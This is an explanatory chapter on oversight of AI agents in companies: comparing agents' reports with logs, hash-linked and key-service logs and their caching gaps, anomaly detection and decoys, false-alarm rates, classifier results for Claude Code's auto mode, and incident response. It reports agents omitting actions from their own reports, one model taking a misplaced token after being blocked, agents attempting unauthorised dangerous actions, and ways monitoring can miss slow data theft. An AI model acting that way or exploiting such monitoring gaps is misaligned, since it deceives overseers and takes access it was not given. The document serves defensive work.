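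An agent's own report of its work can't replace a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs for 5,115 sessions with coding agents and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions taken. Much of the omission is ordinary summarising, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But reports left out more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

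The table shows what a company could record when Maya's agent compares supplier contracts.

| What to record | Example | System that can record it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity and version | Contract agent, version 2.4 | Identity service |
| The person it acted for, and what that person approved | Maya; read 120 contracts until 3 p.m. | Identity service |
| The instruction | Compare the terms on late deliveries | The agent's controlling program |
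| Each tool call, with its details | Open contract 57 | The agent's controlling program |
| Each file opened | Contract 57, at 2.14 p.m. | Storage service |
| Each decryption request | The data key for contract 57 | Key management service |
| Each destination | Summary sent to Maya | Mail gateway or network |

If every system also records the same reference number for the task, an investigator can match their entries.

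Logs are more useful when they include the details of each tool call. An entry showing that an agent sent an email is of little use to someone investigating a leak if it doesn't show who received it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examined a draft internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft's minimum log includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient.

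The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records a company needs to prove a particular claim about its agent.

### Why one log is not enough

Zhao describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms it in the chat window. The agent's log records the confirmation, and the mail gateway's log records the delivery. But the firm's policy requires an approval from its authorisation server, whose log shows none. An auditor who saw only the agent's log might have concluded that the email was properly approved. The auditor can't tell whether anyone approved another email, because the firm has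 lost an hour of the server's log.

An agent's log may also be wrong. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a log an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it. Language models made these judgements by reading the source code, and a model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16.

Some logs were incomplete even though nobody had tampered with them. In 19 of 28 runs, the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left out tool calls that the model had generated. When a reply contained several tool calls, for example, the controlling program rejected it and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

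Dai and colleagues then made careful changes to copies of agents' logs. One AI reader spotted 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the intact ones. Another spotted 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. A human panel spotted 37%. When the researchers compared each log with a second one kept outside the agent's program, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 intact logs. They tested only coding tasks, but the advantage of comparing logs should carry over to office work, because even a careful reader with a single log has nothing to compare it with.

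### Decryption logs and their gaps

A key management service is a good place to keep a second log because it runs outside the agent's environment, and the agent must normally send it a request to get an encrypted file's data key. An agent that gained control of the computer it runs on could delete the logs there, but it couldn't alter the key service's log without administrative access to that log.

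AWS CloudTrail logs calls to AWS's key management service. The example in AWS's *Decrypt* shows the account that made the request, the time and the internet address. CloudTrail leaves out the plaintext, so the log doesn't become another copy of the data. For files in S3, the encryption context in a log entry can also identify the file. CloudTrail also logs some failed requests, which may reveal an agent trying to open files it isn't allowed to read.

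These logs have gaps. A company that uses S3's default encryption can't track key use, because it has no key of its own. An administrator can also exclude all events from AWS's key management service from a CloudTrail log. AWS can't recover events missed this way, but CloudTrail records the change to the setting, so the company can set an alert for it.

Caching, where a program keeps a data key for reuse instead of requesting it again, causes a less obvious gap. S3 has a similar feature called Bucket Keys. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes how S3 temporarily keeps one key for a whole bucket and uses it to handle many files, which can cut the cost of key management requests by up to 99%.

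With Bucket Keys on, S3 contacts the key management service at least once for each account or role that reads from the bucket, but not for every file. If Maya's agent opened 120 contracts, the log might contain one decryption event instead of 120, and that event would identify the bucket but not the contracts. A limit of 120 decryptions an hour therefore wouldn't keep the agent to 120 contracts an hour.

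Applications that encrypt their own files can cache keys too. AWS advises caution with this feature, but it can save money. NICE Actimize, which makes financial crime detection software, cut its key management costs by 77% through caching, according to AWS's *Caching KMS data keys in multi-thread environments*.

A company can leave key caching off for its most sensitive archives. AWS designed Bucket Keys for workloads with millions or billions of files, so they would probably save little on an archive of 40,000 contracts. For other archives, the company can have the storage service log each file request.

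### How hash-linked logs reveal tampering

An append-only log lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. Someone with enough control over the system may still be able to get around this rule, so many designs also link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Write *x*ᵢ for the content of entry number *i*, and *H* for the hash function. In the system described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), the hash stored with each entry is, in simplified form,

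*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *x*ᵢ)

Each hash depends on the one before it. If someone changes entry 500, its stored hash no longer matches its content. If they recalculate that hash, entry 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. A checking program recalculates the hashes from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash. The company can make this detectable by regularly copying the latest hash to a place that the log's administrators can't change. If it does so every hour, nobody can alter an entry made before the last copy without detection, but someone could still remove more recent entries unnoticed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log still requires trust in its operator if the same organisation controls everything.

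Hash links also can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent's log a hash chain, then made the controlling program leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs. A chain can't reveal an action that nobody logged, either. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another hash-linked system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. A company therefore needs a second log to find missing entries, in addition to the hash links that protect existing ones.

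### Unusual behaviour and decoys

A common way to find harmful actions in a log is to compare the logged actions with the agent's normal behaviour. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents and defences against them, suggests measuring which tools an agent uses, how often it uses them, and what details it gives them. The system can then raise an alert when the agent suddenly deletes many files or sends out an unusual amount of data.

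Detection is difficult because an agent's normal work varies so much. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that averages give false confidence in these conditions. Its example is an accounting agent that handles a simple bank reconciliation in one session and a complex analysis of many documents in the next.

Suppose an agent opens 20 documents in each of 99 routine tasks and 2,000 in one fraud search. The average is about 40 per task. An alert set at ten times the average would flag the legitimate fraud search but miss a routine task in which the agent opened 300 documents. Comparing each task with others of the same type would avoid both errors, but an agent that took a few extra files every day could still go unnoticed.

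A decoy is a file or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as a fake payroll file or an access token that opens nothing. Any use of it raises an alert, so decoys don't require a definition of normal behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was blocked, it took a misplaced token from an internal system. A decoy token in the same place could have revealed this behaviour without giving the model any access.

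Decoy files are harder to manage than decoy credentials. Backup and indexing programs open every file, so the company has to exempt them from the decoy alerts. An AI assistant might also find a fake payroll file and quote its figures to an employee as real, so the company should keep decoy files out of the search index and watch for agents that open them directly. Decoys also can't detect an agent that misuses only the files its task requires.

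### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It then raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The probability that an alert is true is

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

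If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 84 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers, to find nine harmful actions.

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. The table applies this argument to the same million actions.

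| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

A perfect catch rate barely helps, while a hundredfold cut in false alarms makes almost half the alerts true.

The company can also run the detector only on the kinds of action that are more often harmful. If 10,000 actions a day involve sensitive archives or messages to outsiders, and all ten harmful actions are among them, the original detector would raise 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones. It would miss any harmful actions outside that group, so the company has to choose carefully which actions to check.

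According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alert is expensive, but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies for how long to wait before responding. Waiting is riskier with an agent that can copy 1,000 documents a minute. *SoK* suggests a milder first response, such as pausing the agent's tools or requiring approval for its actions. A false alarm then delays a task, which is much less serious than wrongly accusing an employee.

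### Measured results from a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that blocks actions a classifier considers dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried a dangerous action the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

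The classifier works in two stages. A quick check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reviews the flagged actions. On its own, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage greatly reduces false alarms but increases misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

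At a rate of 0.4%, 4,000 in every million actions would be wrongly blocked. This is tolerable because a person doesn't have to check each block. The agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

In a later test, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and one of its permission requests was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests refused about 5% of the time. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their employer's files.

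Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

These results come from the company that sells the product, and they concern programming. They also provide little evidence about the reading of confidential files, because auto mode lets the agent read files without a check by the classifier. The classifier might stop the agent from sending a payroll file to an outside website, but it wouldn't stop it from opening the file. A company that wants to control what the agent reads has to rely on permissions and its own logs.

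### Stopping the agent

An alert protects data only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI responded to an alert on 5 July 2026 by shutting down the affected service and revoking agents' credentials. However, it resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Speed matters as well. Security chiefs told Trellix that they take about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, according to Help Net Security. A fast agent could copy a large archive in that time. The company should therefore decide beforehand who may stop an agent, and let that person do so without waiting for proof of harm. The response then has four steps:

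1. **Suspend the agent.** The security team stops its tools, scheduled jobs and helper agents, and blocks its outgoing connections. It keeps the agent's memory and session records, because deleting the virtual machine would destroy evidence.
2. **Revoke its tokens.** This includes refresh tokens and any other credentials the agent may have read. Services that check only a token's signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires, so the team also has to disable the agent's account at those services.
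3. **Rotate the keys.** The company replaces any encryption keys that the agent may have obtained or used.
4. **Establish what it read.** Investigators compare the logs to list the files the agent opened and the places it sent data.

Suspending the agent comes first because it is quick and easy to reverse. Rotating the keys first would achieve little, since an agent with a valid account could still have files decrypted under the new keys.

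Caching can delay revocation. While S3 is using a cached Bucket Key, it doesn't check later requests against the master key's policy, so removing the agent's permission to decrypt may not stop it immediately. The company should therefore also remove the agent's permission to fetch the files.

### What key rotation can't undo

Rotating a password or token means replacing it and cancelling the old one, but rotating a master key often does much less. AWS says rotation doesn't re-encrypt existing data or replace the data keys that protect it. AWS also keeps every earlier version of the key material until the customer deletes the key, so authorised accounts can still open old files. Rotation therefore doesn't lock out an agent whose account still has permission.

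Suppose the agent has obtained *d*, the readable data key for a contract. The company replaces the master key *k* with a new key *k*′ and uses it to encrypt *d* again. The contract itself is still encrypted with *d*, so anyone who has *d* and the encrypted file *C* can compute

*M* = Decrypt(*d*, *C*)

and read the contract, *M*. To make *d* useless for the stored file, the company has to encrypt the contract again with a new data key and delete the old ciphertext, including any backups. This works only if nobody has already copied *C*.

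If the agent has already copied *M*, changing the keys doesn't protect the copy, because it is plaintext and can be read without a key. The company can delete the copies it controls, such as the agent's notes and summaries, and ask the model's provider and any recipients to delete theirs. It can't verify that every outsider has complied.

The response therefore depends on what the agent read. The company can replace a leaked password, but it can't undo the disclosure of an employee's medical history. If the logs show that the agent read 120 contracts, the company can warn the suppliers concerned. If the logs give only the name of the bucket because of caching, and file requests weren't logged, it may have to assume that the agent read every file there that it could open. European companies normally have 72 hours after discovering a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the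 breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### Keeping the logs confidential

A full log of an agent's work can contain much of the archive that the log was meant to protect. If the log includes everything that Maya's agent read, it holds the text of 120 contracts. An intruder might find it easier to steal the log than to break into the archive.

Logs also record what employees do. Maya's logged instructions could show what she was working on, when she worked, or that she asked the agent about sick leave. Privacy law in many countries requires an employer to have a lawful reason for such monitoring and to collect only the data it needs. In Germany, an employer with a works council, which represents staff, generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees. In the Trellix survey, 46% of security chiefs named privacy, legal and compliance limits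 on monitoring as a barrier to detection, making it the most commonly named barrier.

A separate account for the agent reduces this conflict, because the company can log the agent's actions in detail without logging everything Maya does. It can also limit what the log reveals in several ways:

- **Redaction.** The log keeps the name of the file, the time and the destination, but leaves out the text. Microsoft makes a similar division for Copilot. Its audit log shows when someone used Copilot and which items it accessed, while the prompts and answers are stored separately.
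- **Separate encryption.** The company encrypts sensitive parts of the log under a key that neither the agent nor its administrators can use. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of entries by default and lets the company disclose them one at a time.
- **Restricted review.** Reviewers normally see only the basic facts of each action. Opening the text requires a specific alert and a second person's approval, and the system logs that access too.

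Each of these makes investigations harder. A redacted log may show that the agent sent Maya a summary, but not whether the summary included a supplier's bank details. A company could keep full text for a few weeks and basic facts for longer, so investigators have the details when they are most likely to need them.

Deleting text from a hash-linked log would normally break the chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* links fingerprints (hashes) of the content rather than the content, so it can erase old text and keep proof that an event took place. However, a fingerprint can reveal short, predictable content. Someone with the fingerprint of a salary between £20,000 and £200,000 could quickly find the salary by trying all 180,001 whole-pound amounts. Adding a long random value to the salary before computing the fingerprint prevents this, provided the company erases that value along with the text.

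Somebody also has to read the alerts. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes a checklist for healthcare organisations that monitor access to shared patient records. It calls for a lawful basis, a privacy impact assessment, a named senior owner and reviewers with time set aside. It allows alerts to be reviewed only five days a week, with a backlog of up to two weeks. That may be enough to catch an employee who looks up a neighbour's records, but an AI agent can read thousands of files over a weekend. A company therefore needs someone who can suspend an agent at any hour.
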